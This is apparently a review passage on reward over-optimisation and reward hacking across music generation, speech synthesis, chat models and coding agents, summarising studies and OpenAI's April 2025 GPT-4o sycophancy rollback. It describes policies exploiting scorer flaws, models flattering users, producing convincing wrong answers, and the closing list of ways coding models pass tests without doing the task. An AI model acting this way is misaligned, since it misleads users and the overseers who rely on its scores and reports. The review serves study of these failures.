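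Single votes are also noisy. Two of the TuneJury researchers labelled 30 pairs from Music Arena, a website where users vote on generated music, without seeing the votes. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the users on only 19 and the other on 21. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a reward model can disagree with many votes and still reflect a taste that several people share.

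None of these figures measures a reward model's errors on the clips that training will produce. In MusicRL, people voted on clips from a different version of the generator than the one Cideron and colleagues trained, and optimisation then moved that generator's output further from the rated clips.

### How far each reward could be pushed

Cideron and colleagues report that training began to over-optimise the user preference reward in under 2,000 steps, while the rewards for text match and acoustic quality took around 10,000 steps to optimise. They think this is why training on all three rewards at once worked less well than training first on text match and acoustic quality, then briefly on user preference. For the second stage, they also replaced the reference model with the policy trained in the first.

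The table compares the main runs. The scores show the change during training, and the win rates come from human raters who compared the selected checkpoint with the original model.

| Reward | Steps at the selected checkpoint | Text match | Acoustic quality (1–5) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.58 | 3.5 | – |
| Text match and quality | 10,000 | 0.71 | 4.4 | 83% |
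| User preference | 2,000 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Text match and quality, then user preference | 10,000, then 1,000 | Slightly below 0.71 | Slightly above 4.4 | 87% |

Training on user preference alone lowered text match only a little by the selected checkpoint, but further training lowered it drastically. This fits the earlier test, in which the preference network did as well without the prompt. Such a network will hardly lower its score for a clip that doesn't match the prompt, so the policy could drift away from the prompt without losing much reward.

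A run that optimised acoustic quality alone showed a different sign of over-optimisation. It raised predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.6, more than any other run, but after about 10,000 steps its clips began to score lower on the preference network. That network was not used in the run's training, so its scores served as a held-out measure. These scores are still uncertain, because heavily optimised clips may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

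Cideron and colleagues selected checkpoints by their scores and by listening to the clips. The listening is hard to reproduce, but the policy had not been trained to pass that check. They then asked raters with more than six years' experience of varied musical styles to compare clips for 101 prompts, with three raters per comparison. The model trained on text match and quality won 65% of comparisons with the original, tied 22% and lost 13%, which gives the 83% win rate when ties are excluded. The model trained on all three rewards in two stages also beat the other two trained models, with win rates of 66% and 62%.

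These results are good evidence that training on imperfect rewards can improve music if training stops in time. They are less useful for comparing the rewards, because raters were told to consider text match, acoustic quality and overall appeal, and one of the models had trained on the first two. MusicLM's users had no instructions and largely ignored text match. Raters also did not hear the checkpoints that appeared over-optimised from their scores, so there are no human ratings across the whole rise and fall in quality. Cideron and colleagues did not measure variety either.

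### Piano pieces trained on predicted enjoyment

*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) examined how training on predicted ratings changes the notes a model writes. The policy was a small model trained on piano music in MIDI, a format that lists each note's pitch, timing and velocity (how hard the player strikes the key). At each training step it wrote eight pieces for each of eight prompts. A program turned the pieces into audio with a sampled piano, and Audiobox Aesthetics, a network from Meta, predicted on a 10-point scale how much listeners would enjoy the first 10 seconds of each. Jonason and colleagues used this prediction as the reward and trained the policy with GRPO for 200 steps, with a β of 0.04. Training took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

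They then compared 1,000 pieces from before training with 1,000 from after it. The trained model:

- left almost no beats empty, and played several notes at once more often;
- wrote about 70 notes in most pieces, where the original model sometimes wrote very few;
- used more low notes, a wider pitch range and more notes from outside the scale;
- played more softly on average, but varied its loudness more within a piece.

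Fourteen people from a university computer science department rated 15 excerpts from each model without knowing which was which. The average rating rose from 4.1 to 5.3 out of 10, an estimated gain of 1.22 points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83). Jonason and colleagues suggest that fewer pauses and more varied loudness explain the gain. Part of it may therefore come from fixing obvious failures, such as pieces with hardly any notes, which would be little evidence about whether the reward ranks a better piece above a good one.

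The reward was not a reliable measure of how good the music was. The trained model's pieces often scored higher than recordings by professional pianists, which the researchers treat as a limitation of the scorer. Scores also depended heavily on the piano sound. When the researchers rendered the same ten pieces with five sets of piano samples, average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.35 to 6.60, a difference as large as the gain in the listening test. The policy couldn't change the samples, but it could choose notes and velocities that suited the set used in training.

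To see what over-optimisation would do, Jonason and colleagues extended training to 1,000 steps, first with the KL penalty and then without it. Predicted enjoyment rose further, and the pieces became much more alike. The evidence is a plot of the pitch and timing of notes, averaged over 1,000 pieces. Varied pieces would average to a blur, but after the longer runs the plot showed distinct patterns. Jonason and colleagues give no numerical measure of diversity, so it is unclear how much was lost. The listeners heard only pieces from the 200-step model, so it is also unknown whether individual pieces from the longer runs sounded worse or were only too similar to one another.

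The listening test used excerpts about 10 seconds long, the same length as the clips the scorer rates. As with the eight-second clips in the chord accompaniment test, neither the reward nor the listeners' judgments could reflect how a piece develops over several minutes.

### Traces of singing in instrumental music

*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific example of an error in a music reward being exploited. The project built a small text-to-music model for a competition that compared the outputs with instrumental recordings. The model takes a TuneJury score as an extra input. In training, each real clip comes with its own score, so the model learns how high-scoring clips differ from low-scoring ones, and a developer can later request a high score.

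The generator trained on scores for full recordings learned to add vocal-like artefacts, because those scores partly depended on whether there was singing. Software had removed the vocals from the training audio, but it may have left traces that occurred mainly in high-scoring clips. Kim and colleagues trained an otherwise identical generator on scores for the instrumental part alone. They then measured the distance between each generator's audio codes and those of real instrumental music, with a lower distance meaning greater similarity. The distance was 0.515 with scores from full recordings and 0.337 with scores from the instrumental part.

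The TuneJury data suggest a source for this preference for singing. Clips from Music Arena had an average score of 0.98 when the user's request included lyrics and 0.54 when it did not. Kim and colleagues note that most of the clips with lyrics came from generators that can sing, such as the commercial systems Suno and Udio. Listeners may have preferred these systems for other reasons, such as better production, in which case the reward model learned to associate singing with being preferred. Adding a voice-like sound to a piano piece would then raise its score without improving it, much as padding raises the score of a written answer.

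The generator exploited this error without reinforcement learning. Like reinforcement learning, conditioning on a score and then requesting a high one favours whatever accompanies high scores, good or bad. Scoring only the instrumental part did not fully solve the problem. The generator still occasionally produced vocal-like sounds, so Kim and colleagues ran every output through vocal-removal software three times.

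### Higher scores and distance from real music

In one experiment in their paper on the TuneJury reward model, Kim and colleagues also repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which a generator builds its clip, so as to raise the clip's TuneJury score. TangoFlux's score rose from −0.98 to 0.58, its clips moved closer to a reference set of real music, and text match improved. Another model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but its clips moved further from the reference set and text match fell slightly. Optimisation seems to have improved the weaker clips and worsened the better ones, although two generators are too few to establish a pattern.

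In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the model's weights through expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own best outputs. A generator with 120 million parameters produced 900 clips for 100 prompts, and they trained it further on the 90 clips with the highest scores. They tried three learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights.

| Learning rate | Reward | Distance from real music | Text match |
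|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.26 | 1.76 | 0.092 |
| 0.000001 | −0.10 | 2.05 | 0.111 |
| 0.000005 | 0.11 | 2.04 | 0.120 |
| 0.00001 | 0.15 | 2.43 | 0.116 |

The distance measures how differently generated and real clips are distributed across groups defined by their audio codes. Kim and colleagues interpret the rise in both reward and distance as the usual sign of reward exploitation. They note that nothing in the reward discourages the generator from moving away from real music.

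The evidence for exploitation is weaker than it looks in the table, partly because the distance is noisy at this sample size. When the researchers used TuneJury for best-of-*n* sampling with another generator, again on 100 prompts, the distance rose from 0.77 with one sample to 1.30 with four, then fell to 0.72 with 32. The increase of 0.3 in two of the three training runs is much smaller than these swings. Greater distance also does not necessarily mean worse music, since listeners might prefer clips unlike the reference set. The trained generator was also tested on the same 100 prompts that had supplied its training clips.

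Repeating the procedure lowered the reward itself. At the lowest learning rate, it dropped from −0.10 after one round to −0.22 after two and −0.43 after three, lower than before training. This is a failure of optimisation, not reward hacking. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to each round drawing its clips from a model that the previous round had narrowed.

They also argue that exploitation is evidence that TuneJury captures real preferences, because a random score would not produce such a consistent divergence between reward and distance. But a scorer that measured only loudness could also produce one. TuneJury's accuracy on human votes is better evidence.

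Expert iteration had a different result in the competition entry. It raised the reward from 0.03 to 0.52 and moved the clips closer to real instrumental music, reducing the distance from 0.47 to 0.43. The training data may be the main reason for the difference. For most of this stage, Kim and colleagues mixed 64 selected clips into about 535,000 real ones, whereas the experiment in the table trained only on the model's own clips. They also selected clips by both text match and reward. This explanation is plausible, but a controlled comparison would have to confirm it because the two experiments used different distance measures and different versions of the generator.

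No listeners judged the optimised clips in either set of results. The automatic measures were also not fully independent of the reward, because TuneJury and the distance and text-match scores all use audio codes from the same two existing networks. If those codes don't capture a flaw, neither the reward nor the automatic measures will detect it.

### Complete songs and related scorers

The same question about independence applies to complete songs. In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that writes a critique of a song and then scores its coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, structure and overall musicality. They trained it on 2,199 songs from SongEval, a collection of generated songs with expert ratings. On 200 further songs, its predictions had an average squared error of 0.23 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.29 for a network that scored the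 audio directly. It also picked the listeners' favourite in 71.4% of 733 pairs from Music Arena. Three other music reward models were within a percentage point of that, and 733 pairs are too few to rank the four models.

Zhuang and colleagues used the average of the five scores to train a song generator with GRPO, making only one pass through 500 examples. On 100 test prompts, all nine automatic measures improved. The five SongEval measures rose by 0.05 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale. On Audiobox Aesthetics, predicted enjoyment rose from 7.33 to 7.45 and production complexity from 6.37 to 6.52, while the other two hardly changed.

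The SongEval measures are weak confirmation because their scorer was trained on the same collection of expert ratings as the reward model and may share its errors. Audiobox Aesthetics is a better check because it was trained on other ratings, but it showed only small gains. SMART's results also show that a policy's music can score higher on Audiobox Aesthetics than professional recordings do.

As a control, Zhuang and colleagues trained another policy with a reward model that wrote no critique. That policy improved less on every measure. They suggest that the simpler reward model's scores fell in a narrow range and so gave the policy too little information to distinguish good songs from bad ones. But GRPO normally rescales scores within each group, so compressing them evenly would not change the updates. The simpler model also ranked the test songs about as well as the full one. If the difference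 between the two policies is real, it probably comes from how the reward models compared the policies' own songs, which the SongEval test did not measure.

Zhuang and colleagues did not test for exploitation or diversity, and they had no listeners judge the trained generator. They produced each test song by always choosing the most probable token, which gives one song per prompt and hides any loss of variety between attempts. This method also sometimes made the generator repeat itself at the end of a song and produce a long stretch of noise, so their main comparison used only the first four minutes. Most of the gains were about twice as large on the full recordings, so the trained policy may have produced less noise at the end, which would be a real improvement but not the same as writing better songs.

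## Synthetic speech that scores better and sounds worse

Developers can check generated speech more objectively than generated music, by counting transcription errors. But a speech recogniser can transcribe a flat reading perfectly. In one Korean and one Mandarin experiment, training on transcription accuracy reduced errors but produced speech that listeners liked much less.

### What the usual speech rewards measure

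In many text-to-speech systems, a model generates tokens and a decoder turns them into sound. The model finishes an utterance by producing an end token. Developers can also give it a short recording of a voice to imitate.

The transcription reward depends on the error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words or characters divided by the length of the intended text. Extra words can push this rate above 100%. For speaker similarity, a separate network turns each recording into a vector that identifies the voice, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the generated speech and the reference recording. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines these two parts with a prediction of audio quality. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) uses only transcription and speaker similarity, and reports that the transcription reward fluctuates late in training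 and becomes less informative.

Neither score is designed to measure natural pitch and phrasing. A good recogniser gives the same transcript whether the speaker sounds interested or bored, and a good speaker network gives the two readings nearly the same code because the voice is the same.

The transcription score can also favour a particular delivery. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) notes that slower speech is easier for recognisers. GRPO can amplify small differences in score because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. If seven of eight outputs have perfect transcripts and the eighth has one wrong character, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.6, however little the error lowered its score. If livelier readings cause slightly more transcription errors, training will make those readings rarer.

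### Fewer errors and flatter speech in a Korean call centre

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, studied this problem in speech for a Korean call centre. (Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech.) They trained a model on 36,000 hours of Korean, then on 18 hours of one speaker's side of conversations with customers. Next they applied GRPO with a reward that combined character error with a likelihood score.

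The models were tested on 50 utterances from real calls. In blind comparisons, 27 listeners chose which of two recordings had more natural pitch and flow. Their 596 votes gave each system a chess-style rating.

| Model | Character error | Preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO on transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
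| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO on transcription produced the lowest error rate and the lowest preference rating. If the utterances averaged 30 characters, the improvement in error rate amounts to about ten characters over the whole test. On the Elo scale used in chess, the 396-point drop in preference rating means listeners would choose the starting model in about nine of ten comparisons. A plot of pitch values shows a narrower spread after training, which fits the listeners' judgement, though Shin and colleagues don't quantify the narrowing.

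They then added speaker similarity to the reward to counter the monotony. Similarity rose, but the model often failed to produce an end token and kept generating audio after it had spoken the text. Anything the recogniser transcribes from this extra audio counts as an error. Listeners still rated this model above the monotone one.

The reward formula casts doubt on Shin and colleagues' description of the endless outputs as a partial hack of the objective. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of terms for transcription (weight 0.5), likelihood (0.3) and similarity (0.2). Raising the cosine similarity from 0.7 to 1 would only make up for a fall in the transcription term from 0.95 to 0.89. Widespread errors would probably have lowered the total reward, in which case this was mainly a failure of optimisation. But a few very long outputs could also have produced the high average while most outputs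 scored well.

Speaker similarity can improve without this failure. In *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026), reinforcement learning raised similarity on all three test sets and lowered transcription errors on two of them. On the third, the error rate rose only from 0.74% to 0.77%.

### Rounds of 200 human preferences

Shin and colleagues addressed the problem by training directly on people's choices. In each of three rounds, they generated new speech with the current model, collected 200 human judgements between pairs of outputs, and trained on them with DPO. They used the previous round's model as the reference model and did not reuse pairs from earlier rounds.

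Only round 2 had a higher preference rating than the starting model. Round 1 lowered the rating from 1150 to 1097 and doubled the error rate. The paper's text describes 1097 as a rise, which is true only relative to the GRPO model.

Even the gain in round 2 is uncertain. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each system was in about 130 comparisons, so each rating has a margin of error of around 60 points. Round 2 was only 40 points ahead of the starting model, and it was the best of three attempts. Shin and colleagues suggest that later rounds helped less because the preferred and rejected outputs had become more alike. That could explain why the ratings stopped improving, but not why they dropped 126 points in round 3.

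The rounds also began with the original model rather than the monotone one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred preferences can train a speech model without the collapse that GRPO caused, but it doesn't test whether they can restore a model that has already collapsed.

The benefit probably came from what the listeners judged, not from DPO itself. In *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) compared different readings of the same text by the same model. DPO training reduced prosody variation in CosyVoice 2 by about 19%, which they describe as a trade of diversity for intelligibility. In another model, MaskGCT, the reduction was only about 3%.

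### Long pauses in speech for older listeners

A reward for speaking style can fail in other ways. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to produce Cantonese speech that suits older people. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once as they would speak to older adults and once in a neutral news style. The researchers trained a reward model to score the elder-facing style higher, then used GRPO to train a speech model on that score combined with a pronunciation reward.

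The professionals spoke slowly, and the trained model exaggerated this. Its test utterances averaged 27.6 seconds, including 11.5 seconds of silence, while the real recordings averaged 19.3 seconds, including 5.4 seconds of silence. Almost three quarters of the extra time was silence. Eight listeners aged 66 to 83 rated this speech 2.70 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for speech from the model before GRPO and 3.45 for the real recordings.

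The reward model did not detect the problem. In the published examples, it scored two generated versions at 3.50 and 3.67, and the real recording at 2.67. These are individual examples, not averages, but they show that it had learned to favor slow speech with pauses without evidence of how much was too much.

Other common measures would have been little help. Pitch varied 18% more than in the real recordings, so the speech would have passed a check for monotony. The recogniser made errors on 11.6% of syllables, more than before GRPO (9.9%) but fewer than on the real recordings (13.8%). An error rate below that of real speech is therefore weak evidence of quality.

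Han and colleagues repaired the reward model by retraining it on the policy's own outputs, which they ranked above the neutral speech but below the professionals' recordings. After five rounds, silence was back to 6.0 seconds and the rating to 3.54, the same as before GRPO. A further stage with 5,000 new sentences, which gave the policy more varied text to train on, raised the rating to 3.78.

### Clicks that raise an emotion score

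In emotional speech, the reward often comes from a classifier that recognises emotions. *HPRO* (2026) warns that optimising such scores can make speech much harder to understand. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a policy learned to raise the classifier's score by producing mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t".

The training method may have made the flaw easier to find, because it passes the reward model's gradient directly back to the policy. Training can therefore move towards an error in the reward model before any sampled output has fully exploited it.

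Twenty listeners gave this policy 3.65 for emotion and 3.61 for naturalness, compared with 3.52 and 3.72 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The difference in naturalness is within the margin of error, so the reported clicks are stronger evidence of exploitation than the ratings. Wang and colleagues then trained the classifier to be less confident and less sensitive to small changes in the sound. A policy trained on that classifier scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness.

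### A model that learned to stop early

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, found that a speech model made more errors when its token probabilities were more spread out, so they trained it to favour sequences it already gave a high probability. The reward was the sequence's probability raised to a power greater than 1, rather than a recogniser's score or human ratings. During training, the model sometimes began to cut its sentences short.

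This reward can favour stopping early. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping 50 tokens before the proper end, and otherwise continues in one of *e*<sup>50</sup> equally likely ways. Squaring the probabilities gives the early stop a weight of 10<sup>−12</sup>. Each full continuation gets about *e*<sup>−100</sup>, so all of them together get *e*<sup>−50</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. The early stop now outweighs all the proper endings combined, because its probability is concentrated in a single sequence.

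The researchers reduced the problem by starting with a power of 1 and increasing it gradually, and by using a learning rate that rose at first and then declined. With a fixed learning rate, output length was more likely to drop suddenly. The final model's character error rate on difficult Chinese sentences was 6.5%, down from 13.7%.

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the direct advantage of short sequences, but predictable sounds can still score well. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026), on speech editing, uses such an average and warns that it could favour silence or repetition. The paper therefore adds a transcription reward.

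### Setting the reward to zero above an error threshold

A developer can also refuse any reward to speech with too many errors. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, did this for a model that voices characters in Chinese drama scenes. Their style score *S* is the average log-probability that a separate audio model gives to the original recording when the generated version of the same line comes before it. With *c* as the character error rate, the reward is

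$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c>0.2\\ S+15-10\,c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At a typical style score of −4.7, an output without errors gets a reward of 10.3, one with 20% errors gets 8.3, and one with 21% gets zero.

The table shows the effect of removing parts of the reward. Listeners rated how well the speech suited the character and scene, on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

| Training | Character error | Style score | Listener rating |
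|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Style reward only | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Transcription reward only | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| Both, with the threshold | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

When trained on the style reward alone, the model added fixed, repeated sounds to the ends of utterances and got the best style score but the worst listener rating. When trained on the transcription reward alone, its speech became flatter. These results support the Korean result in another language, with a different model and listeners who were judging role-play.

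The combined reward clearly worked, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The reward also subtracts 0.1 for each percentage point of error, and the gap in style score between the best and worst rows is only 0.16, so the subtraction alone might have been enough.

A threshold also blocks only the faults its metric detects. The speech with long pauses for older listeners had an average syllable error of 11.6%, so much of it would probably have passed a 20% limit. And when every output in a group exceeds the limit, the rewards give GRPO no training signal.

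### Adding duration, pitch and emphasis to the reward

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, tried to reward some of the missing qualities directly. To stop speech from slowing down, they penalised each output for differing in length from the median of its group. This also lowered the word error rate slightly, from 3.38% to 3.33% in Chinese. But the median changes with the policy, so the penalty can't correct a slowdown shared by the whole group.

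They also rewarded variation in pitch and differences between outputs for the same text. Error rates rose slightly, to 3.41% in Chinese, but they report that this version did best in subjective evaluation. They give no ratings, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Some sampled outputs repeated tokens and never reached an end token, and filtering these out made training more stable.

*EmphTTS* (Li, Rech and colleagues, 2026) cites the Korean study as a reason to reward prosody explicitly. The paper adds a score for stressing the right words to the usual transcription and similarity rewards. Reinforcement learning raised emphasis accuracy from 0.67 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, as measured by a different network from the one in the reward. Word errors on the same test fell from 4.5% to 3.3%. Listeners preferred the trained version's emphasis in 44% of comparisons and the untrained version's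 in 30%. The policy controlled only the total length of each utterance, while the rest of the speech model stayed fixed, so it had few ways to exploit the reward.

### Simple statistics for each symptom

Pitch variation within an utterance is an easy test for monotony, but it misses much of prosody. Yang and colleagues asked 20 raters to judge pairs of readings of the same text by how different the two sounded. The usual measure of pitch difference correlated with their ratings at only 0.30. A measure that counts the edits needed to turn one reading's speech tokens into the other's reached 0.77, partly because it also captures rhythm.

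The statistics in the table need a baseline, such as real recordings of the same texts. They take little effort to compute and can reveal a symptom, but a normal value doesn't show that the speech sounds good.

| Rewarded quantity | What listeners hear | Cheapest statistic to check |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription accuracy | Flat, monotone speech | Variance of log pitch within each utterance |
| Transcription accuracy | Slower speech | Duration per syllable |
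| Transcription accuracy and speaker similarity | Speech that continues after the text ends | Share of outputs without an end token |
| Resemblance to careful speech for older adults | Long pauses and stretched delivery | Share of silence and total duration |
| Emotion classifier's score | Mouth clicks and harsh plosives | Listeners' naturalness ratings on a small sample |
| The model's own sequence probability | Sentences that break off | Number of speech tokens relative to text length |
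| Style match alone | Repeated sounds at the end | Character error rate |

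## Exploited rewards in text and code

Penalizing transcription errors at least keeps generated speech intelligible, but written answers have no equivalent measure. Developers therefore train chat models largely on reward models fitted to people's choices between two answers. Those choices depend partly on how an answer looks and whether it agrees with the reader. For code, a program can run the answer and check the result, which removes most questions of taste, but a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task.

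### Length, lists and confident tone

Long answers differ from short ones in many ways, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't show that a reward model responds to length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both answers in the pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three commercial chat models acting as judges.

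The reward models favoured the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs and the answer with a list in 89.5%. The preference for lists is less worrying than it looks, because people usually shared it. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vague claims, at more than half of the pairs, which is worse than random guessing.

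Bharadwaj and colleagues tested agreement with the user through questions that expressed an opinion. The chat models favoured the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models favoured it about as often as people did overall, but often disagreed with them about individual pairs.

The evidence on confident tone is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test tone; the closest feature they tested was jargon, which can give an impression of expertise.

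They also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Optimising for such a moderate preference can lead a policy to use lists in almost every answer. Suppose a reward model learns the preference for lists exactly and scores answers as otherwise equal. If annotators prefer lists in 65.5% of comparisons, the reward difference is ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. At a β of 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a list by *e*<sup>6.4</sup>, or about 600. A policy that began with lists in 20% of its answers would end with them in more than 99%.

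Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained. As with the length correction for DPO, removing one known bias left others in place.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much a given reward increases it. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and the starting model endorses that belief with probability *p*. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the average of *e*<sup>R/β</sup> over the answers that agree with the user, and *m*<sub>0</sub> the average over those that correct the mistake. At the KL-penalised optimum, the probability of agreement changes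 by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

If every agreeing answer earns 0.1 more reward than every correcting one, and β is 0.1, then a model that initially agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time. At a β of 0.02, it will agree 97% of the time. The effect is small when the model is already nearly certain to correct the user, because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*). If the model initially agreed 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap at a β of 0.1 raises agreement to only 0.27%.

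Exponentiating the reward gives the highest-scoring answers extra weight. A few answers that agree with the user and earn very high rewards can therefore increase sycophancy, even if answers that correct the user score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to a set of questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-*n* sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts as *n* grew and less sycophantic on the others, so the same reward model can push a policy in either direction depending on the prompt.

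A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model on the full set of prompts, even though the reward favoured correction on most of them. This could be because the reward gaps were larger on the minority of prompts where sycophancy was favoured, or because the answers written to instruction differed from those the policy produced by itself.

In the derivation, the reward gap originates with the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, rating buttons in a chat product are a particularly risky source of reward.

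### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. It finished the release on 25 April 2025. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

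OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

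OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and several other checks missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

The user trial was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers and how much people use the product. A policy trained partly to earn approval can do well on all three by pleasing users, which also raises its reward.

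OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment. Its post gives no figures and does not compare the model with a version trained without the new ratings, so how much each change contributed is unknown. In its first, shorter statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations point to how OpenAI chose and weighted rewards.

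### Stories with the same openings and emotional arcs

In creative writing, the symptom may be visible only when many outputs are compared. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines the type of opening and the emotional arc (how the mood develops from beginning to end) in generated stories. Both became much less varied during post-training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity.

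Researchers have usually judged such methods by the variety of words or by the distance between texts' embeddings, the numerical codes a network gives them. Texts can score well on both measures and still share a plot. For example, a hundred stories about a lighthouse keeper, a chess player, a nurse and so on might all open with a description of the weather and move from grief to acceptance. Their vocabulary and subjects would differ, but a reader who tried several would find them alike.

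According to the paper's preliminary diagnosis, the preference data implicitly favoured certain patterns and training amplified them. If so, penalising repeated words would not help much, because the policy could keep the favoured patterns and vary the wording.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using a reward model fitted either to human judgements of such arguments or to general chat preferences. In a programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

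They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
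|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

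Later work has undermined the claim that this happens under ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering policy received only the first 480 or so tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Neither the policy nor the reward models could reliably identify the right answer, so training could reward little except a plausible argument.

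Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing information therefore explains why accuracy did not improve, but something else must have contributed to its slight decline in the original setup.

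Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately because real raters often can't check everything, but the original paper does not mention this. Its human judgements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are poor evidence about training in which the reward model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About 30% of the programming prompts were also cut short, so the programming result is uncertain too.

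### Passing a check without doing the task

In that experiment, a program that handles only the two simplest cases passes the programmatic check and earns the full reward. Stricter tests help, but a model that can run commands and edit files may be able to access the tests themselves, or information that reveals the answers.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts such exploits into six groups:

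- using answers or hints left in files near the task;
- changing the code or settings that produce the measurement;
- skipping required steps and inventing their results;
- satisfying a weak format check or proxy measure without producing the required content;
- writing special cases for the visible tests;
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score.

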